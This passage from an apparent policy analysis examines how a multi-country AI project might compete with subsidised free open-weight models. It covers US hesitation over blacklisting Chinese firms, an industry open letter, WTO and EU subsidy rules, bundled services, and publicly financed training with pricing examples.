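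The US has hesitated to do even that. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found no general ban on Chinese open models in the American commercial market as of October 2026. In a bloc of ten countries, all ten governments would have to accept friction with Beijing, and any member that didn't take part could offer its companies cheaper AI.

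#### The July letter

The American technology industry mostly opposed restrictions on open models. On 24 July 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter came amid growing speculation that the Trump administration might restrict such models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

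The letter argues that open weights let companies use AI without paying frontier prices for every task and prevent power from concentrating in a few hands. It concedes that a developer loses control of a model after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but replies that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never see. It asks the government to help start-ups get computing power, invest in shared training data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

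OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at first (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google later joined a list of more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic did not. Caixin Global reports that Anthropic had been urging policymakers to treat Chinese open models as a matter of national security.

Many of the signatories sell complements such as chips or cloud computing, and Shepard (2026) notes that Nvidia could gain. Companies with such interests would lobby against a bloc's restrictions, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. The later signatories include SAP and Siemens from Germany, Nokia from Finland, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada and Sakana AI from Japan. If a joint project asked its members to keep free models out, they would have to overrule some of their own best-known technology companies.

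### Does trade law reach a free download?

Trade law offers the bloc little help against free model weights. The World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies lets a country put an extra duty on imports that a foreign government has subsidised, if they injure its own industry. But the agreement covers only goods, and governments have never settled whether downloads count as goods, services or neither.

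Even if open model weights counted as a good, a duty on them would be hard to collect. A 25% duty on a free model would raise nothing. Officials could in theory base the duty on the size of the subsidy instead, but downloads do not pass through customs, and a single imported copy can be duplicated any number of times at home. For services, WTO rules require members to negotiate limits on subsidies, but members have not agreed on any.

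The European Union has a stronger tool in its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, in force since 2023, which covers services as well as goods and lets the European Commission act against subsidised companies that do business in the EU. The Commission could investigate a Chinese lab that sold subsidised API access to European customers. It would find it harder to act against a lab that only uploaded files to an American website. One remedy listed in the regulation is to make the company publish the results of its subsidised research, which an open-weight lab has already partly done.

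These rules therefore threaten a sponsor that sells its models cheaply more than one that gives them away. If a bloc enforced the rules strictly, it might push an outsider to switch from selling models cheaply to giving them away.

### Selling more than the model

The bloc could also rely less on the model for income. Labs already keep customers through software, support and legal guarantees, and a joint project could add services suited to public bodies, such as hosting inside each member country or certification for use in hospitals.

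Suppose these extras are worth $10 a month to every buyer after subtracting the cost of providing them. The leader's most profitable price against the quality-80 free model then rises from $14 to $19, excluding the cost of the extras. Its share of potential buyers rises from 50% to 75%, and its profit rises from $5 to $11.25.

Hosting and certification give the joint project an advantage only while they are exclusive to it. A European cloud company could remove that advantage by offering the same services with the free model. If open models move profits to other parts of the industry, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* argues, the bloc's own companies may collect them. The joint project might still receive very little of the money unless its members taxed those profits.

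### Paying for training from public money

Francis proposes that the US government guarantee or directly finance the training of frontier models. The public would get versions with reduced abilities, while the government and its partners kept the full ones. This would extend an existing arrangement, in which Anthropic sells Fable widely and limits the more capable Mythos to approved users.

A joint project could copy this, which would protect training from a spoiler better than any of the trade or procurement measures. But selling a weaker version would make the free alternative look better. If the project had a model of quality 100 but sold only a version of quality 90, its gap over the quality-80 model would shrink from 20 to 10, and its profit would fall from $5 to $2.50. The members would also have to pay whatever sales did not cover. Ten countries with no sales income would each pay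 $3 billion in the first year and almost $16 billion in the third, based on the earlier full-price estimate for staying at the frontier.

The members could let the project sell its models and promise in advance to cover any shortfall up to a fixed amount, which would cost them less than paying for everything. Outside investors would then have less reason to withdraw when a free model appeared. Bolton and Scharfstein's theory of predation depends on that kind of withdrawal. If the sponsor believed the promise, it might also be discouraged from paying for a release, since the project would go on training anyway.

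Other measures would do less. A law against publishing weights would bind only labs inside the bloc. Chip controls and defences against distillation could delay the sponsor's next model but could not withdraw one already released. The bloc could publish the weights of its own models after a delay, which would leave fewer users for the sponsor to win but would also reduce the project's sales.
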